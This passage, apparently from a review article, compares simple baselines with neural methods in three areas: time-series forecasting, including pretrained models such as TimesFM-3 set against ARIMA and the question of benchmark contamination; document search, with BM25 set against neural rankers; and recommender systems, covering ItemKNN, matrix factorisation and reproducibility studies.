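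The amount of data also seems to matter. PedalMe has 540 values (nodes times time steps), Chickenpox about 10,000, WikiMaths about 780,000, and the traffic datasets between 3 and 25 million. PedalMe is too small to judge. On the others, linear models win on Chickenpox and lose by 8% on WikiMaths and by 17 to 36% on traffic. With so few datasets this could be a coincidence, but it agrees with the long-horizon results, where PatchTST's clearest lead over linear models was also on a large traffic dataset.

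Networks also rely on the series being similar, because they usually apply the same weights to all of them, while the linear models in this study have separate weights for each node. Martin and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they could calculate the largest possible gain from using the graph. They simulated 50 linked nodes, each with its own dependence on its past. When the nodes were similar, a graph network called T-GCN achieved 88% of the possible gain over ARIMA. This fell to 32% as the nodes became more different, but adding two parameters per node kept it at 80% or above. In a second test, they delayed the influence of the neighbours, and T-GCN did much worse than ARIMA until they gave it a separate path for each node's own history.

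Unlike the other two tasks, anomaly detection doesn't need an accurate forecast. A sudden spike is far larger than any reasonable model's forecast error, so a network that forecasts normal behaviour 10% more accurately may catch exactly the same spikes. Accuracy starts to matter when the anomaly is subtle, as with the changes of shape on which KAN-AD scored 0.771 and the linear model 0.479.

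## Pretrained forecasting models against classical methods

The networks described so far were trained on the same dataset they then forecast, so they had too little data when that dataset was small. A forecasting foundation model is trained in advance on a huge, mixed collection of other series. It can then forecast a new series from its history without any further fitting, which is known as zero-shot use. Google, Amazon and Datadog have released such models. The simple baselines for them are classical methods such as ARIMA, which are fitted to one series at a time. In the most careful comparison so far, neither kind of model does better overall.

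### Training and zero-shot use

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. The model is a Transformer with 330 million weights, which Google pretrained on more than a trillion time points (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*). The data came from a public collection of series, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026, *Foundation or Formula?*).

Like PatchTST, the model cuts each series into patches, here 32 steps long. It forecasts by contiguous patch masking and is trained in a matching way, which Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) describe in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. During training, the model learns to fill in a run of hidden neighbouring patches from the rest. To forecast, it fills in hidden patches added after the last known value, all at once. This is a direct forecast, whereas earlier versions of TimesFM forecast iteratively.

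TimesFM-3 predicts nine quantiles for each future step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Earlier TimesFM models and several rivals learn their quantiles by minimising the quantile loss. For quantile $q$, true value $y$ and prediction $\hat{y}$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y - \hat{y}) & \text{if } y \geq \hat{y} \\ (1-q)\,(\hat{y} - y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y} \end{cases}$$

For the 90th percentile, predicting 90 when the truth is 100 gives a loss of 9, while predicting 110 gives a loss of 1. The average loss is therefore lowest when about 90% of outcomes fall below the prediction. For the 50th percentile, or median, the loss is half the absolute error. TimesFM-3 uses its median prediction as its single best forecast.

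TimesFM-3's weights stay fixed after pretraining, so it uses 48 months of sales data only as input, while ARIMA uses the same data to estimate its few weights.

Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. A ranking of pretrained models can't show whether any of them beats ARIMA.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Contamination means that a model's training data contain the test data, or information about them. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only about 6% were absent from every model's pretraining and fine-tuning data. Lag-Llama, an early foundation model, was pretrained on some of the ETT series that others use for testing. Such overlaps are hard to spot because datasets circulate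 under several names. For example, one electricity dataset is also known as ECL and ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014.

Even a small overlap between training and test data can greatly lower a model's measured error. GIFT-Eval compared two versions of Moirai, another foundation model, one trained on a clean collection and the other on a collection that included 0.1% of the test data. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the contaminated version's average percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long ones. The gap was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest. These figures are rough. The two versions were trained on different collections, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. The results also list the same six pairs of errors under two different datasets, which must be a copying mistake.

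Information can also leak between series that cover the same period. Meyer and colleagues trained a small Transformer to forecast the S&P 500 stock index through the crash of early 2020, without including that index in the training data. The average error during the crash was 190 when the training data included seven other stock indices for 2020, and 217 when those indices stopped in December 2019. The first version had learned the shape of the crash from the other markets, and the two versions did equally well after the crash.

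A fair test needs data from after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison, so that no model could have trained on it. Meyer and colleagues suggest new competitions and artificial test data, among other options.

### Nine simulated processes

Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated every test series themselves, so TimesFM-3 cannot have memorised any of them, although it may have trained on similar artificial series. They wrote down the processes, methods and statistical tests on 8 September 2026, before making any forecasts. The public copy of this protocol dates from the next day, so outsiders can't confirm that it was written before the forecasts were made.

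Five of the nine processes match a classical method exactly: a one-lag autoregression, the same autoregression with a moving-average term, an ARIMA process with drift, a seasonal ARIMA process, and an exponential smoothing process with a trend and a 12-step cycle. (Exponential smoothing forecasts from averages that give recent values the most weight.) Three match none of the methods: a series whose level suddenly jumps, growth that levels off, and intermittent demand, which is zero about 70% of the time. The ninth is an autoregression whose noise varies over time. There are 200 series for each combination of process and history length (24, 48, 96 or 200 steps), or 7,200 in total. Each method forecast the next 12 steps.

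The classical methods were automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, a smoothing method called Theta, and the average of these three. They also included a trivial predictor that repeats the last cycle, or the last value if there is no cycle. All of these received the length of the cycle, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw history.

Series on different scales need a scaled error, and the main one here is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides the forecast's MAE by a scale $S$ taken from the history. For a history of $T$ steps and a cycle of $m$ steps ($m = 1$ if there is none),

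$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{S} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{i=1}^{T-m}|y_{i+m} - y_i|$$

The denominator $S$ of the MASE is the average error of repeating the value from one cycle earlier. If monthly sales usually differ by 4 from the same month a year before and a forecast misses by 6 on average, the MASE is 1.5. A value above 1 doesn't necessarily mean a bad forecast, because for a series without a cycle, the denominator averages errors one step ahead, while the numerator averages errors up to 12 steps ahead. On the drifting process, every method scored between 3.9 and 5.3.

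To compare methods across the 36 combinations of process and length, Ebrahim and El-Kotory divided each method's MASE by the best one in the same combination:

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-cycle cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
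| Repeating the last cycle or value | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 is never far from the best method, while every classical method does badly somewhere. ARIMA did worst on series with 24 steps of history and a 12-step cycle, because the automatic program had only two cycles to learn from and never chose a seasonal model. Repeating the last cycle was the best method in both of these cases. A forecaster who did that for two-cycle series and used automatic ARIMA for everything else would have had a worst ratio of 1.62, which is much closer to TimesFM-3's 1.31 but still above it.

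The worst ratio wasn't part of the original protocol, and it depends on which methods are compared. In a later check with randomly drawn parameters, the classical methods had to test for a cycle instead of being given its length. ARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, although ARIMA's forecasts were no better. The ratio fell because the trivial predictor no longer had the cycle length, which had made it hard to beat.

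With four or more cycles of seasonal ARIMA data, automatic ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Repeating the last cycle also beat TimesFM-3 at every length. With 96 steps, the trivial predictor had a MASE of 1.005, ARIMA 0.886 and TimesFM-3 1.124. Simple baseline strength is misleading here because its denominator changes sign when the complex model loses to the trivial predictor. It comes out at −1, which would normally mean that the simple baseline had lost to the trivial predictor.

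TimesFM-3's clearest apparent win was on intermittent demand, where its MASE was 22 to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose method. Always predicting zero did better still, with a MASE of 0.67 to 0.72 against TimesFM-3's 0.68 to 0.78. As with the neural spikes, forecasts near zero have low absolute errors when most values are zero, but a shop that used them to order stock would keep running out. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory scored squared errors instead, TimesFM-3 did worse than ARIMA at all four lengths.

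They also ran four other foundation models, whose worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. None was clearly safer than ARIMA, so TimesFM-3's good worst case does not generalize to other foundation models.

### Longer horizons and real data

The advantage also fades at longer horizons. Ebrahim and El-Kotory regenerated the series with a 48-step horizon. For steps 25 to 48, excluding the process that levels off, the worst ratio was 1.41 for ARIMA and 1.80 for TimesFM-3. On the excluded process, with 200 steps of history, the series had already settled near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value.

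Pretrained models can outperform classical methods on real data. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), Chronos-2 has a percentage error of 28% on the EdgeTraffic dataset at a horizon of 1,800 steps, while ARIMA's is above 65%. But the best of the three classical methods has an error above 35%, so comparing Chronos-2 with ARIMA alone makes the gap look much larger than it is.

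The best-known real test data come from the M4 competition, the fourth in a series of public forecasting contests. It ran from January to May 2018 with 100,000 time series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) notes that all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a benchmark that averaged three simple methods. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical ones. The winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network.

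Ebrahim and El-Kotory scored TimesFM-3 on 1,000 of M4's monthly series, next to the forecasts that the contestants had submitted. The M4 score averages two relative errors, and 1 means no better than repeating the last value after adjusting for the season:

| Method | M4 score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Second place in M4 (weighted combination) | 0.831 |
| Winner of M4 (hybrid) | 0.848 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
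| Average of three classical methods | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| M4's benchmark combination | 0.911 |

Without tuning for these series, TimesFM-3 is roughly level with the entries that finished fifth to seventh in 2018, but it barely beats an average of three classical methods. Its lead was larger when Ebrahim and El-Kotory cut the histories to the last 24 months. Its MASE was then 1.046, against 1.096 for the classical average and 1.175 for ARIMA. Ebrahim and El-Kotory could not rule out that TimesFM-3 had been trained on some of these series.

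For a cleaner test, they forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented real-world data ends. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE at 0.540, followed by the classical average at 0.556 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607. Most of this gap comes from a few series, such as short-term interest rates, on which TimesFM-3 continued a recent trend much too far. The medians were close, at 0.411 for ARIMA and 0.426 for TimesFM-3, and the differences were not statistically significant.

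### The break-even study

A pretrained model can forecast a dataset without training on it, but a classical method may catch up once it has enough training data. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, searched 30 datasets for the break-even point, the smallest training set with which any classical method matches the best pretrained model. They ran six pretrained models zero-shot: two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, three of Moirai, and Lag-Llama. The classical methods were ARIMA, exponential smoothing, repeating the last cycle, and XGBoost, which uses gradient-boosted trees. They fitted these on 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the training data.

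On 16 of the 30 datasets, including traffic, electricity and all four ETT sets, no classical method matched the pretrained models at any training-set size. On six others, a classical method needed at most 5% of the training data to match them. These were smooth, slow-moving series such as exchange rates and weather, for which simple extrapolation is hard to beat. On the remaining eight, mostly short series, a classical method needed 20 to 100% of the data. With all the training data, a pretrained model was ahead on 18 of the 30.

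The study measures how many training samples each method uses, not its cost in money. Jerome and Simon say their pretrained-model experiments took about four hours in total on one graphics processor, and the classical ones about an hour on an ordinary processor. Classical methods sometimes need more computation than pretrained models. Ebrahim and El-Kotory measured 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core for automatic ARIMA, which tries many models. TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on 12 threads, which is less computation even after multiplying by 12. But its licence forbids commercial use, so a company would need a separate agreement or another model.

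The 16 wins probably overstate the case for pretraining. To save time, Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing on at most the latest 200 samples. On 13 of the 30 datasets, even 2% of the training data is more than 200 samples, so these two methods used the same 200 samples at every training-set size and could not improve. Jerome and Simon also capped the cycle at 24 steps. The ETT sets with 15-minute readings have a daily cycle of 96 steps, so ARIMA had about two days of data and a cycle length of six hours. The comparison also omitted linear autoregression with a long look-back window, which did so well on ETT and electricity in the long-horizon studies.

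Jerome and Simon used datasets from earlier benchmarks, so contamination is a risk here too. They also gave every model the full history at forecast time, so at the 2% setting a pretrained model could draw on years of data, while the classical methods had fitted their weights on a small part of it.

Their practical rule is to start with a zero-shot model when a series has fewer than 700 training samples and noticeable seasonality. On the ten datasets that fit this description, when less than 20% of the history was available, the classical methods did worse than the pretrained models on four, and the other six had too little data to fit the classical methods. With more history, the classical methods overtook the pretrained models on five of the ten. On M3-Monthly, ARIMA's final MASE was 0.602, against 2.061 for the best pretrained model.

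For other datasets, the researchers recommend a small pilot experiment, because they could not predict the outcome from a dataset's features. A classifier trained on four such features picked the right category 40% of the time, while always guessing the most common category would have been right 53% of the time.

Further training on the target data did not reliably help either. A light form of fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices without changing the original weights, reduced the error by more than 5% on three datasets and increased it by more than 5% on eleven. Laglil and colleagues found consistent gains from fine-tuning, but they used newer models and datasets that often contain hundreds of series. Jerome and Simon had averaged each such collection into one series, which left much less data to train on.

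### The scaling objection

One objection to all these comparisons is that a tie between a classical method and a large network in 2026 would be weak evidence that they will still tie in 2030. The classical method has so few weights that extra data soon stops helping, while the network may keep improving as its developers add data and weights.

More history of the same series helps classical methods a great deal. On the seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA's MASE fell from 2.28 with 24 steps of history to 0.89 with 96, while TimesFM-3's fell from 1.32 to 1.12. But ARIMA did not improve further between 96 and 200 steps, and because it is fitted to one series at a time, it can't learn from other series as foundation models can.

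The best evidence that pretrained forecasting models improve with size comes from Datadog, a company that monitors computer systems. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion weights using one recipe, and each ranked better than the next smaller one. They used no public series for pretraining, so direct contamination is unlikely, although they tuned the recipe on GIFT-Eval's validation data. Their main chart shows ranks, not how much the errors fell. In other model families, larger versions sometimes do worse. Khwaja and colleagues also list the gap with classical methods at long horizons as an unsolved problem.

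Smaller models may stop improving sooner. *Olivia* (2026) describes a model with 5.1 million weights whose error fell as its pretraining data grew from small to moderate, but extra depth brought diminishing returns. Adding more series also adds more kinds of series, which a small model may have difficulty learning.

The history of the M competitions partly supports the objection. INSEAD Knowledge's *Decision makers should rely hybrid forecasting models* recounts that simple methods did well in the first three competitions and that sophisticated ones gained a clear edge only in M4, in 2018. The early results therefore did not show that simple methods would always keep up. Machine learning on its own has also improved since M4. All six pure machine-learning entries in that competition lost to its benchmark combination, which TimesFM-3 now beats by 5% on the monthly sample.

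Recent progress has been uneven, however. The worst ratio in the simulations fell from 2.18 with TimesFM-2.5 (September 2025) to 1.31 with TimesFM-3, but the M4 score improved by only about 1%.

Noise also limits what scaling can achieve. For the simulated one-lag autoregression, the variance formula from the earlier worked example puts the MASE of the best possible forecast at about 1.23. With 200 steps of history, TimesFM-3 scored 1.25 and ARIMA 1.27, so no model, however large, could improve on ARIMA by more than about 3%. For real series, the lowest achievable error is unknown, although *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites work that links the lowest errors of deep models to the complexity of the patterns in their input.

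Scaling should matter most where past values of one series leave out something useful, such as a planned promotion or the behaviour of related products. TimesFM-3 accepts such inputs, but so does a version of ARIMA, and neither Ebrahim and El-Kotory nor Jerome and Simon tested these inputs. Developers who expect scaling to beat classical methods can plot their model's error at several sizes alongside the classical method's error. If the curve flattens just above the classical line, both methods may have reached the noise floor. If it is still falling when it crosses the line, the objection has good support.

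## Recommender systems and document search

Researchers in document search and recommender systems documented weak baselines years before forecasters did. Their early studies are now dated, because they tested models from 1998 to 2019 and search has changed a great deal since. But they still give the clearest account of how a field can publish reported improvements for ten years while its results don't get better. When researchers checked again in 2025, they found some of the same habits among recommender researchers.

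### Keyword search and BM25

In ad-hoc retrieval, a system ranks a fixed collection of documents by relevance to a new query. TREC, a long-running US evaluation programme, supplies document collections, queries and human relevance judgments, and research groups submit rankings. The usual score is average precision (AP). At each relevant document in the ranking, one computes the share of documents up to that point that are relevant, then averages these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them 1st and 4th, the AP is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

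BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s, is the standard simple baseline. It scores a document $d$ by adding up a contribution from each query word $t$:

$$\sum_{t} \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_t\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_t + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

The first factor gives more weight to rare words. In a collection of $N$ = 500,000 documents, a word that appears in $n_t$ = 50 of them has a weight of 9.2, and a word that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The second factor grows with $f_t$, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but levels off. With $k_1$ = 1.2 and a document of average length, the second factor is 1.0 for one occurrence, 1.57 for three and 1.96 for ten. The setting $b$ controls how much the formula penalises long documents.

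A common extension of BM25, called RM3, runs the query once, picks out words typical of the top results, adds them to the query and searches again. A search for "car pollution" may then also find documents that mention only exhaust fumes. BM25 with RM3 needs no neural network and has only a few settings.

### Gains that did not add up

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected the TREC scores published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008 and concluded that there was "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved". In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper on the same survey, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues reported that only three of 108 papers had an ad-hoc score above that of the best automatic system originally submitted to TREC. Terrier, a free search engine running BM25 with query expansion, scored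 0.248 on one collection, which beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

Most of these papers had reported an improvement, often a statistically significant one. They could do so without raising the best known score because each paper compared its method with a weaker baseline. Suppose the best known system scores 0.30. Ten groups each start from a system that scores 0.25, add a different idea and reach 0.27. All ten can report an 8% gain, but the best score is still 0.30.

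Adding all ten ideas to the 0.30 system often doesn't produce the sum of their gains, because the ideas overlap. If two methods both help by finding synonyms, the second adds little once the first is in place, even though the gain reported in each paper is real.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that luck probably raised the best TREC submission's score a little, since it was the winner among many. Their survey also covered only two conferences. But the same method detected progress on a different task, finding key web pages on a topic, where scores kept rising after 2003. This makes it less likely that their method produced the flat trend in ad-hoc retrieval.

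### Neural ranking models in 2018

Nine years later Jimmy Lin, a search researcher at the University of Waterloo, made the same complaint about neural networks. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (December 2018) compared the results of two recent papers, which it did not name, with those of tuned BM25 and RM3 on Robust04, a set of news articles with about 250 queries. Lin tuned the baselines by trying every combination on a grid, 760 settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3, and used the same cross-validation splits as the two papers.

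| Average precision on Robust04 | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best non-neural baseline in the paper | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| Best neural model in the paper | 0.297 | 0.272 |
| Lin's BM25 with RM3 | 0.295–0.297 | 0.296–0.299 |

Paper 1 had a weak baseline even though it tuned query likelihood, another keyword formula, as well as Lin did (0.2499 against 0.2496). It also built its RM3 on top of query likelihood, and RM3 works better on top of BM25. Paper 2 described its BM25 baselines as very strong, although they used no query expansion. As Lin notes, Robust04 was only a side experiment in that paper.

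*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which Lin co-wrote, measured how common the problem is across 109 papers from 2005 onwards with usable Robust04 scores. In 36 of these (33%), the baseline scored below 0.258, the median score of systems submitted to TREC in 2004. In 65 (60%), even the best result was below that of RM3 with default settings. Only six papers beat the best 2004 submission, and the highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or other goals, so not every low score is a failed attempt at accuracy.

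Yang and colleagues also tested whether neural models still improve results when added to a strong baseline. They used five neural models to re-rank the results of BM25 with RM3, and only one, DRMM, improved them significantly. In its original paper, DRMM had raised average precision from 0.255 to 0.279, or 9%. On the stronger baseline, it raised average precision from 0.303 to 0.315, or 4%. This suggests that more than half of the original gain came from the weaker baseline, though some of the difference may come from the code, because the re-test used a software library's version of DRMM.

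All five networks learned relevance from judgments on about 250 queries, which is very little data. Lin accepted that neural models might do well at search companies, which could train on millions of clicks, but asked why networks that supposedly capture meaning should need click data at all.

### Lin's recantation

Within a year, a method built on a pretrained Transformer narrowly beat the 2009 record on Robust04, with an average precision of 0.3697. It used BERT, which Google released in late 2018 after training it on a huge amount of ordinary text. Lin's group trained BERT further to judge relevance, using other kinds of text because Robust04 has no sentence-level judgments. They then used it to score individual sentences and combined the best sentence scores with the keyword score.

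Lin then withdrew the criticism in *The neural hype, justified!*, an essay in the December 2019 issue of the same journal.

The recantation concerns neural search, and the 2018 comparison still stands. The two unnamed papers did have weak baselines, and the new models were convincing partly because they beat strong baselines. A gain over a well-tuned BM25 with RM3 was stronger evidence of progress than a gain over a baseline that scored 0.25.

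### BM25 against neural retrieval in 2024–26

BM25 still beats neural search on some collections. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval* (2024) tested whether noisy data was holding neural models back on Touché 2020, a dataset for finding arguments on controversial questions. Cleaning the data raised the neural models' scores by up to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but BM25 remained ahead.

The size of the collection also matters. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 500 questions about the files of a fictional company. They kept the questions, the relevant documents and the deliberately misleading documents fixed, and added ordinary files until the collection grew from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The same language model wrote the answers in every set-up. One alternative to BM25 was dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers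 and the system looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. Another was an agent, a language model that searched and opened the files itself, using up to 80 model calls per question.

| Answer score (%) | 1,144 documents | 21,614 documents | 511,959 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 64.9 | 50.5 |
| File-searching agent | 77.4 | 62.6 | 30.7 |
| Dense retrieval | 58.1 | 44.2 | 29.9 |

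The agent does slightly better than BM25 on the smallest collection, where it processes 39 times as much text per question. On the largest collection it is 20 points behind BM25. It ran out of calls on 31% of the questions there, but its accuracy also fell on the questions it finished. Methods that first build a graph of the people and things in the files did worse than BM25 at every size they could handle. For one of these methods, LightRAG, Wang and colleagues estimate that building the graph for the full collection would take about four years on a single server.

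Dense retrieval may be the weak baseline in this study. Wang and colleagues used a small embedding model with 0.6 billion weights, and a larger one might have closed some of the gap. The misleading documents probably don't favour BM25, since many were chosen from its top ten results.

BM25 also makes a good first stage. *SAG2* (2026) combines BM25 with a decision model that makes a limited number of judgments per question. On the same benchmark, the combined system scores 77.3 on the smallest collection, against 74.4 for BM25 alone, and 62.5 on the largest, against 50.2. Wang and colleagues independently obtained nearly the same BM25 scores, so the gain is over a replicated baseline.

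### Nearest neighbours against neural recommenders

A recommender system suggests items such as films or products, usually from records of what each user has watched, bought or clicked. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 papers at four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 that proposed a neural recommendation method. They tried to rerun all 18 methods with the original code and data, and succeeded with seven. Simple heuristics often beat six of the seven.

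One such heuristic is ItemKNN, short for item-based k-nearest neighbours. It recommends items whose users overlap with those of the items a person already likes. If $n_i$ users chose item $i$, $n_j$ users chose item $j$ and $n_{ij}$ users chose both, the similarity of the two items is

$$\text{similarity}(i, j) = \frac{n_{ij}}{h + \sqrt{n_i\, n_j}}$$

The constant $h$ lowers the similarity of items that have few users.

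Suppose Ana has watched films A and B, and the system has to choose between recommending C and D. Films A, B and C have four viewers each. C shares two viewers with A and one with B. D has a single viewer, who also watched A. Without the constant $h$, C and D are equally similar to A, because 2/4 and 1/2 are both 0.5, even though D's similarity rests on one person. With $h$ = 2, C's similarity to A is 2/(4 + 2) = 0.33 and D's is 1/(2 + 2) = 0.25.

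The system then adds up each candidate's similarities to the films Ana has watched. C gets 0.33 from A and 1/(4 + 2) = 0.17 from B, for a total of 0.50. D gets only 0.25, from A, so the system recommends C. In practice, the system counts only each item's $k$ most similar items and may give less weight to very active users or very popular items. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 combinations of settings for each dataset, with $k$ from 5 to 800 and $h$ from 0 to 1,000.

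The table shows some of their results. Each row uses a metric from the original paper that measures how many relevant items appear near the top of the list. The trivial predictor recommends the most popular items to everyone.

| Neural method and dataset | Trivial predictor | ItemKNN | Neural method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN, CiteULike-a | 0.180 | 0.812 | 0.807 |
| CMN, Epinions | 0.543 | 0.382 | 0.420 |
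| MCRec, MovieLens 100K | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.308 |
| NeuMF, Pinterest | 0.166 | 0.710 | 0.702 |
| NeuMF, MovieLens 1M | 0.304 | 0.483 | 0.549 |
| SpectralCF, MovieLens 1M | 0.185 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| Mult-VAE, Netflix | 0.078 | 0.209 | 0.263 |

On Epinions, the trivial predictor, which the original paper hadn't included, beats every other method. SpectralCF does no better than the trivial predictor on random splits of the data. It had beaten the best heuristic by 50% on the split its designers shared, but the mix of popular and unpopular films in that test set was very different from what random sampling would produce.

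Two of the rows favour the neural method, so Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues added a stronger simple baseline, SLIM. This linear regression uses a weighted sum of a user's other choices to predict whether they will choose an item. On MovieLens 1M, the best heuristic has a simple baseline strength of 0.77 against NeuMF, and SLIM has 1.04. On Netflix, SLIM gets 0.255 against Mult-VAE's 0.263 in the metric shown, and the two are level on a metric that gives more weight to the top of the list. Mult-VAE is the only one of the seven neural methods that clearly beat all the heuristics.

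*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods. The researchers took the neural methods' settings from the original papers and tuned only the simple methods. This is reasonable, since the neural methods' designers had tuned them on the same data, but retuning might have improved some of the networks.

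### Matrix factorisation, tuned carefully

The task in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) is to predict how many stars a user will give a film. The main baseline is matrix factorisation, an older learned method that represents each user and each film by a list of numbers, called an embedding. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The error measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE) on MovieLens 10M, a dataset of 10 million ratings.

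For five years, papers that introduced new methods had reported poor results for matrix factorisation on this dataset. Rendle and colleagues ran it again:

| Method | RMSE in earlier papers | RMSE when re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, gradient descent | 0.803–0.826 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorisation, Bayesian | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Bayesian, with rating dates | – | 0.7587 |
| Bayesian, with dates and viewing records | – | 0.7485 |
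| Best newly proposed method (2017) | 0.7634 | – |

The Bayesian version went from one of the worst methods to a tie with the best. The correction of 0.056 is about three times the 0.018 improvement that new methods had reported from 2013 to 2017. One caveat is that the last re-run result uses viewing records that include which films a user rated in the test set, though not the ratings themselves. Leaving out these records slightly increased the errors. The version with rating dates doesn't use them and still beats every new method.

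Statistical tests hadn't caught the bad set-up. One paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline. Standard deviation measures how much results vary across repeats of the same set-up, so it can be small even when a bad set-up makes every result wrong by about the same amount. Reproducible code doesn't help either, because rerunning it reproduces the bad set-up.

Rendle, Zhang and Koren contrast this with the Netflix Prize, which ran until 2009 and paid for lower error no matter how old the method was. Published errors for basic matrix factorisation fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 as teams kept working on it. That drop of 0.011 is larger than the best team's improvement over a year of the contest, from 0.8712 to 0.8616. Rendle, Zhang and Koren concede that careful tuning might improve the newer MovieLens methods too.

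### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) repeated the 2019 study with neural models designed to infer why a user is browsing. Of the 13 recent papers they found in top venues, they could run the code for five (38%), almost the same share as in 2019. Each of the five models lost to at least one tuned traditional method.

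The newest model, BIGCF from 2024, included 20.6% of the relevant items in its first 20 suggestions on the Gowalla dataset, against 24.5% for a simple graph heuristic. On Amazon Book, BIGCF included 9.9%, against 15.2% for the simple baseline ItemKNN. Another model, KGIN, came with a dataset in which test data had leaked into the training data for 17,290 of 23,566 users. Training KGIN once on its largest dataset took about 33 hours, while ItemKNN took under three minutes and was more accurate.

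The case against IDS4NR, which aims to recommend less obvious items, is weaker than Shehzad and colleagues suggest. They write that the simple methods also beat it on a combined score for accuracy, variety and novelty, but in their own MovieLens results one version of IDS4NR scores 0.454 and the best simple method scores 0.217. The simple method finds more relevant items (0.119 against 0.084). However, IDS4NR draws its suggestions from 39% of the catalogue and the simple method from 18%, so a shop that wants to promote its whole range could prefer IDS4NR.

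Poorly chosen settings can also lower a neural model's score. DGCF scored 0.133 on Gowalla with its designers' settings and 0.173 with settings that other researchers had tuned. The best simple method still scored higher, at 0.183. Shehzad and colleagues also cite work in which some graph-based networks beat well-tuned traditional methods, so their results don't extend to all neural recommenders.

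*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) re-tests a language-model recommender alongside several simple baselines. It could not rerun two of the models in the original comparison because the official repository contained no code for them.

### Why weak baselines survive

Researchers spend more effort on tuning their own model than on tuning the baselines. Lin, like Merity, suspects this is because a better baseline makes the new method look less impressive, and adds that the bias needs no bad intent. None of the five papers that Shehzad and colleagues reran had shared its baseline or tuning code, so a reviewer couldn't have checked the tuning. Several fixed the embedding size at 32, 50 or 64 for every model for fairness, although the best size differs between models. The effect of embedding size varies, and for matrix factorisation on MovieLens 10M, increasing it from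 64 to 512 only reduced the error from 0.7756 to 0.7720.

Researchers who try to run a baseline well can still get weak results. Rendle and colleagues point out that a method may depend on steps that its experienced users consider too obvious to write down, such as shuffling the training data. Lin also cites work that found at least half a dozen variants of BM25 and query likelihood under the same names, and they don't all perform equally well.

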